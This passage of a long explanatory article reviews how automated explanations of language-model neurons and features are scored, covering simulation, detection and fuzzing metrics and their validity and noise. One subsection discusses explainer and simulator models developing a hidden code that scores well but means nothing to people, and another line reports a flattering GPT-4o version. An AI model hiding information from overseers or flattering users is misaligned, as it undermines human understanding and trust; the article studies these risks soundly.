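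Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Charbel-Raphaël's whole way of arguing. He said that big breakthroughs have uses nobody can imagine beforehand, and that Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this would justify any research at all, and that people still have to compare the particular difficulties of each approach. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

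*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related objection to DeepMind's approach. It argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, is closer to DeepMind's position. It argues that the field mainly lacks good criteria for judging its work, and proposes asking whether a finding enables concrete decisions outside interpretability research. By that standard, a set of labels is valuable if it leads someone to retrain a model or delay a release, however many units it covers.

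Potts defends interpretability against most of these criticisms, but in August 2025 he wrote that he still could not point to a safety success story. His example is a version of GPT-4o that was extremely flattering to users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a set of activations to find the cause. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour for now. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

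## Does a high score show that an explanation is true?

OpenAI's 2023 project produced far more labels than people could check, so it scored them automatically. Its main method, simulation scoring, tests whether someone who has read only the label can predict when the neuron fires. *NeuronScope* (2026) calculates the same kind of score and treats it as a measure of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches the neuron's behaviour.

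### How simulation scoring works

In OpenAI's project, the simulator was GPT-4, the same model that wrote the labels. It estimated an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that this estimate is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gives to each. For example, if it gives 8 and 10 a 50% probability each, the estimate is 9.

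The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, calculated over every token in all the texts together:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulator's prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages. If a neuron's activations on "The film opened in 2001" are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 1, 0 and 8, the score is 0.99. Halving every prediction would not change the score, because correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their overall size.

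The score also depends on which texts are used. Because neurons fire rarely, OpenAI used top-and-random sampling. According to Huang and colleagues, each score came from ten texts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. The random texts are meant to penalise labels that are too broad. A label like "words" would lead the simulator to predict high activations everywhere, including in random texts where the neuron is inactive.

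Top-and-random sampling can also give high scores to incomplete labels for polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings. A neuron's strongest texts may all share one of its meanings, and a label for that meaning can then score well even if it leaves out the others. Atkinson and Feucht explain that OpenAI wanted to see how well its method would work if polysemantic neurons were no longer a problem.

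### The ablation score

Correlation doesn't take into account whether a wrong prediction would matter to the rest of the model. OpenAI had another method, ablation scoring, that does. Researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions, let the subject model finish its computation, and see how much its probabilities for the next token change. For comparison, they also replace the activations with the neuron's average activation. The score is

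1 − E[D(simulated, original)] / E[D(average, original)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the tokens in a text. It is zero when the two sets are identical. E is the average over texts. If using the simulated activations gives an average divergence of 0.02 from the model's original probabilities, and using the neuron's average activation gives 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions that are no better than the neuron's average score 0.

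Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute because researchers have to rerun the subject model with altered activations. Correlation scoring needs only the activations they have already recorded. OpenAI found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for the ablation score and mostly used it instead. However, both scores rely on the same simulator, and neither can reveal a mistake that appears only in texts nobody sampled.

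### What OpenAI found in 2023

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. The average was 0.151, according to Choi and colleagues. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, repeated the process on 480 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons, with GPT-4 writing the labels and a different simulator, and got an average of 0.12. (They describe OpenAI's set-up a little differently from Atkinson and Feucht, with 60,000 excerpts instead of 50,000 and five shown to the explainer instead of 20.)

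Scores were lower for neurons in deeper layers and fell sharply as the subject model grew. The low scores were partly due to GPT-4's explanations, since people wrote better ones. But a low score could also mean that no short explanation fits the neuron, or that the simulator predicted the neuron's activations poorly from a good explanation.

The best explanations, for more than 1,000 neurons, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI wrote that, according to GPT-4, these explanations accounted for most of each neuron's "top-activating behavior". This description doesn't cover what the neurons do when they fire more weakly. OpenAI added that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

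Some high scores were probably also due to luck, since anyone who picks out the highest scores will include some labels that happened to be tested on favourable texts. Lee and colleagues selected neurons whose original scores were above 0.35, then had GPT-4 write new explanations using OpenAI's original prompt. The new scores averaged only 0.23. Part of the drop may be due to the different simulator, or to the extra refinement that OpenAI's published explanations had received. But for randomly chosen neurons, the average was only about 0.03 below OpenAI's, so these differences probably don't explain the whole drop.

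### An audit of the best labels

Huang and colleagues tested whether high-scoring explanations were accurate. They found about 1,700 neurons, roughly 0.6% of the total, with explanations scoring at least 0.8, and sampled 300 of them at random. If the score reliably indicated accuracy, these explanations should have been among OpenAI's most accurate.

For each label, the researchers built two sets of sentences. To measure precision, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted the label, had it put each in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

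OpenAI's best labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, giving an average F1 of 0.56. On average, neurons didn't fire on about a third of the inputs that fitted their labels, and half the inputs on which they did fire didn't fit them. The labels still did far better than ones the researchers paired with neurons at random, which had an F1 of 0.00.

Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. This suggests that a label scoring 0.95 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.8. It doesn't show that the score is useless for telling a bad label from a good one, because all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range tend to be weak.

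Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas correlation gives most weight to strong activations. Some of the inputs that the labels didn't cover may have activated the neuron only weakly, so recall for strong activations could be higher than the reported figure. But the low cut-off can only raise precision, because even the weakest activation counts as a success, and precision was still only 0.64.

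A wrong label can still be plausible. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "days of the week". The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening", but it tended not to fire when the day didn't follow the word "on". It also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". A person looking only at the texts that activated the neuron most strongly might easily have chosen the same label.

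Another neuron was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "a negligible impact on the economy" and "a drastic impact on the economy". The neuron responded about equally to both, so it may have been detecting the size of a change, whether small or large. Huang and colleagues looked at 100 labels that had missed some of their neurons' inputs, and found at least six where the missing inputs included opposites of the labelled concept. In most cases, though, the missing inputs formed a coherent group unrelated to the label, as expected from polysemantic neurons.

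Labels about spelling or other features of a word's form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. The researchers also tried to improve the predictions by combining several neurons with similar labels, using a formula fitted to the data. With 16 such neurons, F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69 with the same kind of formula, so similar labels added little.

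### Why ten texts can miss an obvious mistake

Huang and colleagues show how an inaccurate label can get a perfect score. In their example, a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". All five top texts contain "2000", so the simulator predicts those activations correctly. The mistake can show up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001".

If n% of texts in the collection contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

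1 − (1 − n%)⁵ ≈ 5n%

If 1% of texts contain it, the probability is 4.9%, so the label would get a perfect score about 95% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' test, half the inputs that fit the label would contain "2001". The neuron would not activate on any of them, so precision would be 0.5.

Even when a random text does contain "2001", the score barely suffers. Say each of the ten texts has 64 tokens, the neuron fires equally strongly on one "2000" in each top text, and the simulator predicts the same strong activation for every "2000" and "2001". The score then depends on how many of the random texts contain a "2001":

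| Random texts containing "2001" | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.79 |

The label's score falls below 0.8 only if at least three of the five random texts contain "2001", which would happen about once in 100,000 tries. Using more random texts would help, but it would take 69 for an even chance that at least one contains "2001".

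EleutherAI gives a similar example, in which a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. EleutherAI concludes that simulation scoring is biased towards recall. OpenAI's team had seen signs of this problem. In their paper, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering the "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice that explanations were overly broad. *Circuit Insights* (2025) argues more broadly that simulation scores take little compute but miss many of the ways a description can fail.

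The audit showed that high-scoring labels can have poor recall, despite the bias towards recall. Recall also suffers when the sample leaves out inputs on which the neuron fires. If a neuron fires on dates and cooking terms, but its five strongest texts are all about dates, the label "dates" won't score lower for leaving out cooking unless a random text mentions it.

### How much of the score comes from the label?

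A simulator can also get part of its score without identifying which words make the neuron fire. The five top texts have a higher average activation than the five random ones, so telling the two groups apart produces some correlation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested this on 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons. OpenAI's files list the five top texts first, so Chen used a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every other token. The rule doesn't use the explanation, but it scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

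This result shows that a score of 0.16 or even 0.2 is weak evidence that a simulator has learned anything about individual words from a label. It isn't evidence that GPT-4 took the shortcut, because Chen chose this rule after seeing the data and GPT-4 didn't know the order of the texts.

Chen separates the two skills mathematically:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

In this formula, r_w measures how well the simulator predicts differences between tokens in the same text, and r_b measures how well it predicts differences between the averages of whole texts. η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Someone searching for texts on a topic may only need a high r_b, but finding out which word activates the neuron requires a high r_w, which averaged 0.143 for GPT-4.

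The shortcut can't explain most scores of 0.8. Even a predictor given each text's true average activation, but no information about individual tokens, would score only 0.288 on average. The labels do contain some information. When Chen gave the same labels to Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, it scored 0.197. When Chen shuffled the labels so that neurons had the wrong ones, the score fell to 0.017.

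A separate problem is that a score can change when researchers draw different texts. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for SAE features in two models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 8 billion. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

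variation between features / (variation between features + variation within a feature)

A value near 1 means that each feature keeps roughly the same score from one draw of texts to the next, and a value near 0 means that the scores mostly reflect the draw. For simulation scores, the estimates were −0.02 and −0.05. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there are almost no stable differences between features. The ten or twenty best-scoring features from one draw did not reliably overlap with those from another, although the average score over all features stayed fairly steady. Simulation scores may therefore be more useful for comparing large groups of labels than for choosing individual ones.

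Chen found more stable rankings than van der Ben and colleagues did. Jev scored 49 SAE features on short snippets stored by Neuronpedia and again on longer passages that Chen had cut from web text, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. Chen held each feature's explanation fixed and used a different scorer, so this result doesn't directly contradict theirs, but it suggests that rankings can be stable.

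### Does the model use the neuron as the label suggests?

Everything so far concerns the inputs that make a neuron fire. Huang and colleagues also used interventions to test whether the labels could identify neurons that the model uses to carry a concept. In their example, the model should complete "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. A researcher records a neuron's activation on the first prompt, then runs the second prompt with the neuron set to that activation. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron probably doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task.

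One neuron might be too small a part of the model to change an answer, so the researchers also tested groups. They picked common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels. For each concept they designed two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do perfectly, such as naming the capital of a country, and made 256 pairs of prompts for each task. They then ranked the neurons in three ways:

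- by the score of the GPT-4 explanation linking the neuron to the concept
- by how closely the neuron's activations followed words for the concept
- at random.

They substituted the activations of the top 1% of neurons in each ranking, then the top 6%, and so on up to 100%, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. The exception was numbers, where using the explanations worked better than chance but much worse than the ranking based on activations. For most concepts, a developer deciding which neurons to edit would do about as well choosing at random as using these labels.

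The strong results for the activation ranking show that the test could detect neurons with a causal role, and that choosing neurons by OpenAI's scored labels had missed them. But even with the better ranking, the researchers had to change hundreds of neurons at once to have much effect. They found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the answer in the expected way, so part of the problem may be the choice of neurons as units.

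The labels could still be true as descriptions of inputs. OpenAI had said that its method left out a neuron's effects on the rest of the model. Some neurons may also carry the labelled concept in tasks that nobody tested. Huang and colleagues accept this, and treat each failed task as further reason for doubt, not as disproof.

### What happens when the score becomes the target

Researchers can use a score to produce labels that score higher. OpenAI did this in 2023 when it revised explanations and searched for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain well. Choi and colleagues at Transluce built a system to do this and used it to label all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate labels for each neuron's positive and negative activations.

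The explainer first writes many candidate labels for a neuron, each from a slightly different selection of its strongest texts. A simulator scores them and the system keeps the best. For a neuron that fires on fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", five candidates scored as follows:

| Candidate label (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
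| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific terms | 0.04 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

Here the score worked as intended. Choi and colleagues generated 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons and trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the highest-scoring ones. They then used that model's best labels to train an explainer with only 8 billion parameters, which scored even higher. The trained GPT-4o-mini wrote the full set of labels, at a cost of about $0.046 per neuron.

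One of the researchers wrote labels for 100 neurons to compare with the system's. The system's labels scored 0.61 on average and the researcher's scored 0.55. This is the kind of evidence behind Steinhardt's claim that the group's descriptions were at or slightly above human quality, but it measures quality with the same score that the system was built to raise. The researcher could also revise labels to improve their scores, but tried only about three per neuron, while the system chose the best of 25.

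Choosing the best of many candidates inflates its score even when the candidates are equally good. If 25 labels each have a true score of 0.40, and random variation in the test texts gives each measured score a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the 25 will average about 0.50. Choi and colleagues guarded against this by choosing labels on one set of texts and comparing them with the person's labels on another. The scores of 100 labels differed by an average of 0.04 between the two sets, so the inflation was small.

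But new texts can't correct a bias in how researchers select texts. Each set contained the neuron's 20 strongest texts and only five random ones. If "2000" and "2000 and 2001" were both candidate labels for the neuron in Huang and colleagues' example, they would usually tie on both sets, so their scores wouldn't distinguish the accurate one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not describe what neurons do at lower activations. They also learned from early users of Transluce's tools that steering a model requires precise labels and a score that measures precision.

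### Could the explainer and simulator share a private code?

A label could also score well because it contains information that the simulator can use but people can't. For example, an explainer could get a good score by using an odd phrase that makes the simulator predict high activations on legal terms, even if a human reader would learn nothing about law from it. Atkinson and Feucht call this possibility steganography, the hiding of a message inside something that looks ordinary. It could happen by accident, because selecting and training on high scores could favour such phrases.

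To check whether the scores were mainly due to a hidden code, OpenAI asked people to compare explanations. They preferred the ones with higher scores, which is good evidence against a hidden code. It is weaker evidence that the explanations were true, because people who judge a label against the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can make the same mistakes as the simulator.

People can also rate explanations generously. Five members of Lee and colleagues' team rated GPT-4's explanations for neurons with original scores above 0.35, using OpenAI's display of each neuron's activations. They gave the explanations written with the original prompt an average of about 4.4 out of 5. Explanations produced in the same way for this type of neuron had an average simulation score of 0.23. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but an explanation can evidently look very good to a person without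 helping a simulator predict much.

The risk of a private code is greater in Transluce's system, because Choi and colleagues trained the simulator as well as the explainer. They trained a first simulator to predict activations from randomly chosen candidate labels, then a second on the labels that the first had scored highest. They warn that a simulator trained this way may learn connections between labels and activations that people can't interpret, and may then give higher scores to labels that are harder for people to understand.

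They therefore scored the same 100 neurons with a simulator that had no such training. The system's labels still beat the person's, by 0.38 to 0.34, but both scores were lower and the gap was smaller than with the trained simulator, which gave 0.61 and 0.55. The system's advantage doesn't seem to depend entirely on the trained simulator. A private code could explain some of the larger gap with the trained simulator, but so could that simulator being more accurate.

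Rewording the labels would be a more direct test, since a code that depends on particular phrases should stop working when the same meaning is worded differently. Van der Ben and colleagues tried this with SAE features and found that simulation scores were consistent across paraphrases, with intraclass correlations of 0.86 and 0.93. But their explainers were general-purpose models, so the result doesn't rule out a code in a system like Transluce's, where the explainer was trained on labels that had already scored highly.

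## Which measures of explanation quality can be relied on?

Simulation is hard for a language model because it must predict a neuron's activation on every token in a text from a short label. Since 2024, researchers have tried scoring explanations with easier tasks that smaller and cheaper models can do.

A score from these questions is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A score that isn't valid can be as high for a wrong label as for the right one. A score is reliable if it stays the same when only incidental details of the test change, such as which texts it uses. Several popular scores have problems with both validity and reliability.

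### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI proposed detection and fuzzing in July 2024. Both use a label to sort texts by whether they activate a unit. The group's later paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, explains why such sorting might be enough for SAE features. A feature fires in less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it fires rather than how strongly.

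In detection, a judge (another language model) gets the label and a few whole texts, and predicts which of the texts activate the feature. EleutherAI used 70 texts for each feature, 50 that activated it (five from each tenth of its activation range) and 20 random ones that did not. The judge doesn't have to identify the word responsible. If only the word "simmer" activates a feature, the label "cooking" can still score well, because few random texts are about cooking.

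Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. Researchers mark some tokens in each text, and the judge classifies the marking as correct or incorrect. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", a correct marking of "The film opened in 2001" might highlight "2001", and an incorrect one might highlight "film". EleutherAI marked 50 texts correctly and 20 incorrectly for each feature, choosing the wrong tokens at random.

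Using both fuzzing and detection can reveal why a label scores well. Suppose a feature fires on "the", but only in legal documents, and its label is "the word 'the'". The label scores well on fuzzing because the correctly marked tokens are all "the". It scores badly on detection because almost every random text contains "the", and the judge will classify those texts as activating the feature.

Both methods are much cheaper than simulation. At the prices of July 2024, EleutherAI estimated the following costs for scoring a million features on five texts each:

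| Judge | Detection or fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $125 | $4,700 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,540 | $96,000 |

Using all 70 texts would cost about 14 times as much, but detection with GPT-4o-mini would still come to less than $2,000 per million features.

EleutherAI summarised answers from the judge by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on activating texts and its accuracy on the other texts. A judge that always answers "yes" scores 0.5, whereas plain accuracy would give the same useless answers 0.71 (50/70). The average balanced accuracy of detection and fuzzing had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores. Scores for the same explanation also depended on the size of the judge, so results from different judges aren't directly comparable.

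Fuzzing had a more serious problem. When EleutherAI looked at individual features, the judge recognised almost none of the texts with the wrong tokens marked. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the judge, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. If so, a low fuzzing score may be due to a weak judge rather than a bad label.

Others have still taken these scores as good evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that most of its explanations are faithful. These figures are stronger evidence the harder it was for a wrong label to score well, and the medians don't show how hard that was.

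EleutherAI's later paper adds two scores that don't require yes-or-no answers. Surprisal scoring tests whether a language model predicts the texts that activate the feature better when given the label than when given a fixed dummy label. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and the texts into lists of numbers, then checks whether the label is closer to the activating texts than to the others. Embedding scoring is the fastest of the methods. Surprisal scores agreed least with the other scores, and the paper's authors think their version of surprisal scoring could be improved.

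### Generative scoring

In generative scoring, a model writes new texts that fit the explanation, and researchers run them through the subject model to see whether the unit activates. EleutherAI did this for 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, with ten texts for each. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the new texts didn't activate the feature. Either the new texts were poor examples, or the explanation left out context that the feature needs to activate.

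This makes generative scoring useful for finding labels that are too broad, but it can't find labels that are too narrow. For the pet neuron, which fires on dogs and cats, a model given the label "dog" would produce only examples about dogs. The neuron would fire on all of them, so the label would get a perfect score.

All the methods so far test what makes a unit fire, but some units are easier to describe by their effects. EleutherAI found a feature in a small model called Pythia that fires on unrelated function words and punctuation marks. The texts that activate it suggest no clear label, but it makes the model more likely to produce "she", "her" and similar words next. A correct label such as "promotes female pronouns" could score badly on detection, because the judge would have to work out where the model was about to use one.

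Intervention scoring is meant for these features. Researchers let the subject model write text normally and again with the feature's activation changed. A judge then estimates how probable the label is, given each text. The score is the average of

log p(label | text with the change) − log p(label | text without it)

If changing the activation makes the label ten times as probable, its log probability rises by about 2.3. A very strong change can make the model produce the same few words every time, and these are easy to label whatever the feature normally does. EleutherAI's paper therefore compares features only at the same intervention strength, measured by how far the change shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

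### One framework for many scores

Oikarinen and colleagues found that most published scores for input labels have the form s(a, c), a function of two lists. The list a gives the unit's activation on each input, and c gives how well each input fits the label. For the six pictures used with the pet neuron, a is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the label "dog" gives c = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

Studies that look very different may therefore differ in only a few choices. Researchers have to decide which inputs to use, whether each entry stands for a whole text or a single token, who or what fills in c, and which formula compares the lists. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 studies into this framework and compared 18 formulas. Besides precision, recall, F1, IoU and correlation, they included these:

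- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the two lists agree.
- AUC is the chance that a random input on which the unit fires has a higher value in c than a random input on which it doesn't, with ties counting as half.
- AUPRC is roughly the average precision as the cut-off for fitting the label is lowered and recall rises.
- Cosine similarity is calculated like correlation, but without first subtracting the averages.
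- Mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs that fit the label, minus its average on the rest.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

A good formula should score the right label higher than a label that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this by taking the correct or best available c for a neuron and adding errors to it. In the missing-labels test, they changed each 1 in c to 0 with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they changed random 0s to 1s until the number of 1s doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad.

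The researchers rescaled each formula to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the spoiled list lowered the score by more than 0.001. To pass, a formula had to show this drop for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. It also had to pass on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

The table below shows why the results differ, using the example of a unit that fires on 10 out of 10,000 texts, always with an activation of 1. The correct label scores 1 on every formula. The next two columns give the scores after half its labels are removed and after their number is doubled. The last two show how often each change lowered the score for the real neurons that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, averaged over eight settings with image and language models.

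| Formula | Score, half missing | Score, doubled | Fell: missing labels | Fell: extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95% | 59% |
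| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 24% | 70% |

The first five formulas pass and the others fail. Recall can't detect extra labels because it is calculated only from texts on which the unit fires. AUC includes the other texts, but there are 9,990 of them, so wrongly labelling ten barely changes the score. Accuracy has the same problem in both tests, because nearly all the texts neither activate the unit nor fit the label.

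Mean activation difference fails the missing-labels test for a related reason. The five texts that keep their labels still have an average activation of 1. The five that lose theirs join 9,990 inactive texts and raise the unlabelled group's average only from 0 to 0.0005, so the difference between the two averages barely changes.

All these failures except those of precision and recall largely disappear when the concept is common. SAE features fire rarely by design, so the choice of formula matters most for them.

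Correlation passes the tests only when the inputs are a fair sample. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested it with top-and-random sampling, using 25 of the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and 25 random ones. In the extra-labels test, the score then fell for only 60% of neurons. For a simulated concept present in 0.1% of inputs, doubling the labels lowered the rescaled score by 0.15 with uniform sampling but by only 0.0002 with top-and-random sampling. Nearly all the extra labels are on inputs that top-and-random sampling never draws. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues found poor F1 scores among OpenAI's highest-scoring labels. Anthropic's early work on SAE features used top-and-random sampling with Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, and that combination failed both tests.

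Researchers could keep the sampling method that takes less compute and remove its bias by giving each random text extra weight to represent the many similar texts left out. But a score based on five random texts would then depend heavily on which five they were.

This test adds random extra labels, but a real label that is too broad is more likely to cover related things. For a neuron that detects one breed of dog, such a label is more likely to include other dogs than teapots. Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether this matters on an image model by replacing the random extra labels with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They describe the results as essentially identical. The same formulas passed and failed, but some of the failures were less severe. AUC fell for 52% of neurons, compared with 17% in the random version, and correlation with top-and-random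 sampling fell for 70%, compared with 47%. The random version may therefore exaggerate how often these formulas miss a label that is too broad, but a formula that misses 30% or more of them is still a poor guide.

### What the tests imply for detection and generation

Researchers usually summarise detection results with balanced accuracy or AUC, and both metrics fail the extra-labels test. Detection also relies on a few random texts to expose labels that are too broad.

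Suppose a feature fires on one text in 10,000, and its label fits all of those texts but also 1% of the others. Among a million texts, the label fits about 10,100, but the feature fires on only 100 of them, so the label's precision is about 0.01. EleutherAI's set-up uses 20 random texts, and there is an 82% chance that the label fits none of them. A judge who applies the label correctly would then get every answer right, giving the label a perfect detection score. If the label did fit one of the 20 texts, the score would fall only to 0.975.

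Harder texts would give better evidence of an explanation's precision. EleutherAI recognised that random texts are weak evidence, and experimented with texts that activate features similar to the one being explained. For a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't", these might include other uses of "stop". The method didn't yet account for texts on which both features fire, so EleutherAI put the results in an appendix.

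In generative scoring, researchers usually count only the newly written texts as fitting a neuron's label and treat all the texts in an existing collection as not fitting it, although some of them will. To avoid penalising a good label for this, studies tend to use formulas that are insensitive to these errors, such as mean activation difference. But these formulas also don't lower the score of a label that is too narrow.

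Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated texts only to measure precision and existing texts to measure recall, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit. Another option is to have a model label every text, both generated and existing. This takes more computation, and it only works if the model applies the label correctly.

### Do the scores repeat?

A formula can pass both tests and still give scores too noisy to use. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this noise in simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores for SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. For purity, a judge rates how clearly each text expresses the label, and the score is high if the texts that express it most clearly also activate the feature most.

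They changed one part of the process at a time:

- **Corpus:** texts came from the Pile (a mixed collection on which both sets of SAEs were trained), general web pages, Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Random draw:** in each of five draws, they took ten texts from a feature's 100 strongest.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations.
- **Wording:** they scored each explanation and three paraphrases of it.

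Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. The table shows the intraclass correlation for Pythia, then for Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues consider values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
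| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable overall. It stayed stable when the explainer or the wording changed, but not when the texts did. Fuzzing scored below 0.5 in every row. Its low values for wording are especially worrying, because the paraphrases were supposed to mean the same thing. A low value for corpus is harder to interpret, since a feature that fires mainly on computer code might reasonably get a different score on Wikipedia. But scores also changed a lot between the Pile and general web pages, which are much more alike.

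Detection scores are unstable partly because the judge reads so few texts. With ten activating and ten other texts, a single changed answer moves the score by 0.05. Within each draw on Pythia, the scores of different features had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06. Two features therefore typically differed by about one answer, so any ranking of them would depend largely on luck. Using more texts per feature might make detection considerably more reliable.

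When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten highest-scoring Apertus features stayed in the top ten for both simulation and detection. When the texts were redrawn, the overlap for both measures was close to chance (less than one feature in ten).

The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, but the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, even though Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions. Independent random variation in each feature's score would move an average over 239 features by only about 0.02, so something that affected many features at once must have changed between draws. Simulation averages from a single draw are therefore risky even for comparing large groups of labels.

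These results may not apply fully to OpenAI's version of simulation. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their score as token-level, but in their published prompt the judge is told to give one number per text. A correlation based on a few texts would be much noisier than one based on hundreds of tokens. For one Pythia feature, the explanations from the five draws were nearly identical, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

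The study mainly aimed to test whether such scores can compare types of SAE. The type of SAE accounted for at most 3% of the variation in scores, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15% (the paper's main text puts this at 11%). Corpus, draw, explainer and wording together accounted for far more. The three types tested may be about equally easy to explain, but this much noise would make even a real difference hard to detect. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws and reporting how much the scores change.

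A repeatable score is not necessarily valid. In Huang and colleagues' example, the wrong label "the years 2000 and 2001" would get the same perfect simulation score on almost every sample drawn. F1 and IoU pass the tests with spoiled labels, but the reliability study covered four other scores, so it doesn't show whether F1 and IoU are repeatable.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers rarely know the correct label for a neuron in the middle of a network, so they can't check directly whether the highest-scoring label is right. The last layer of an image classifier is an exception, because training assigns each neuron there to a known class, such as a breed of dog.

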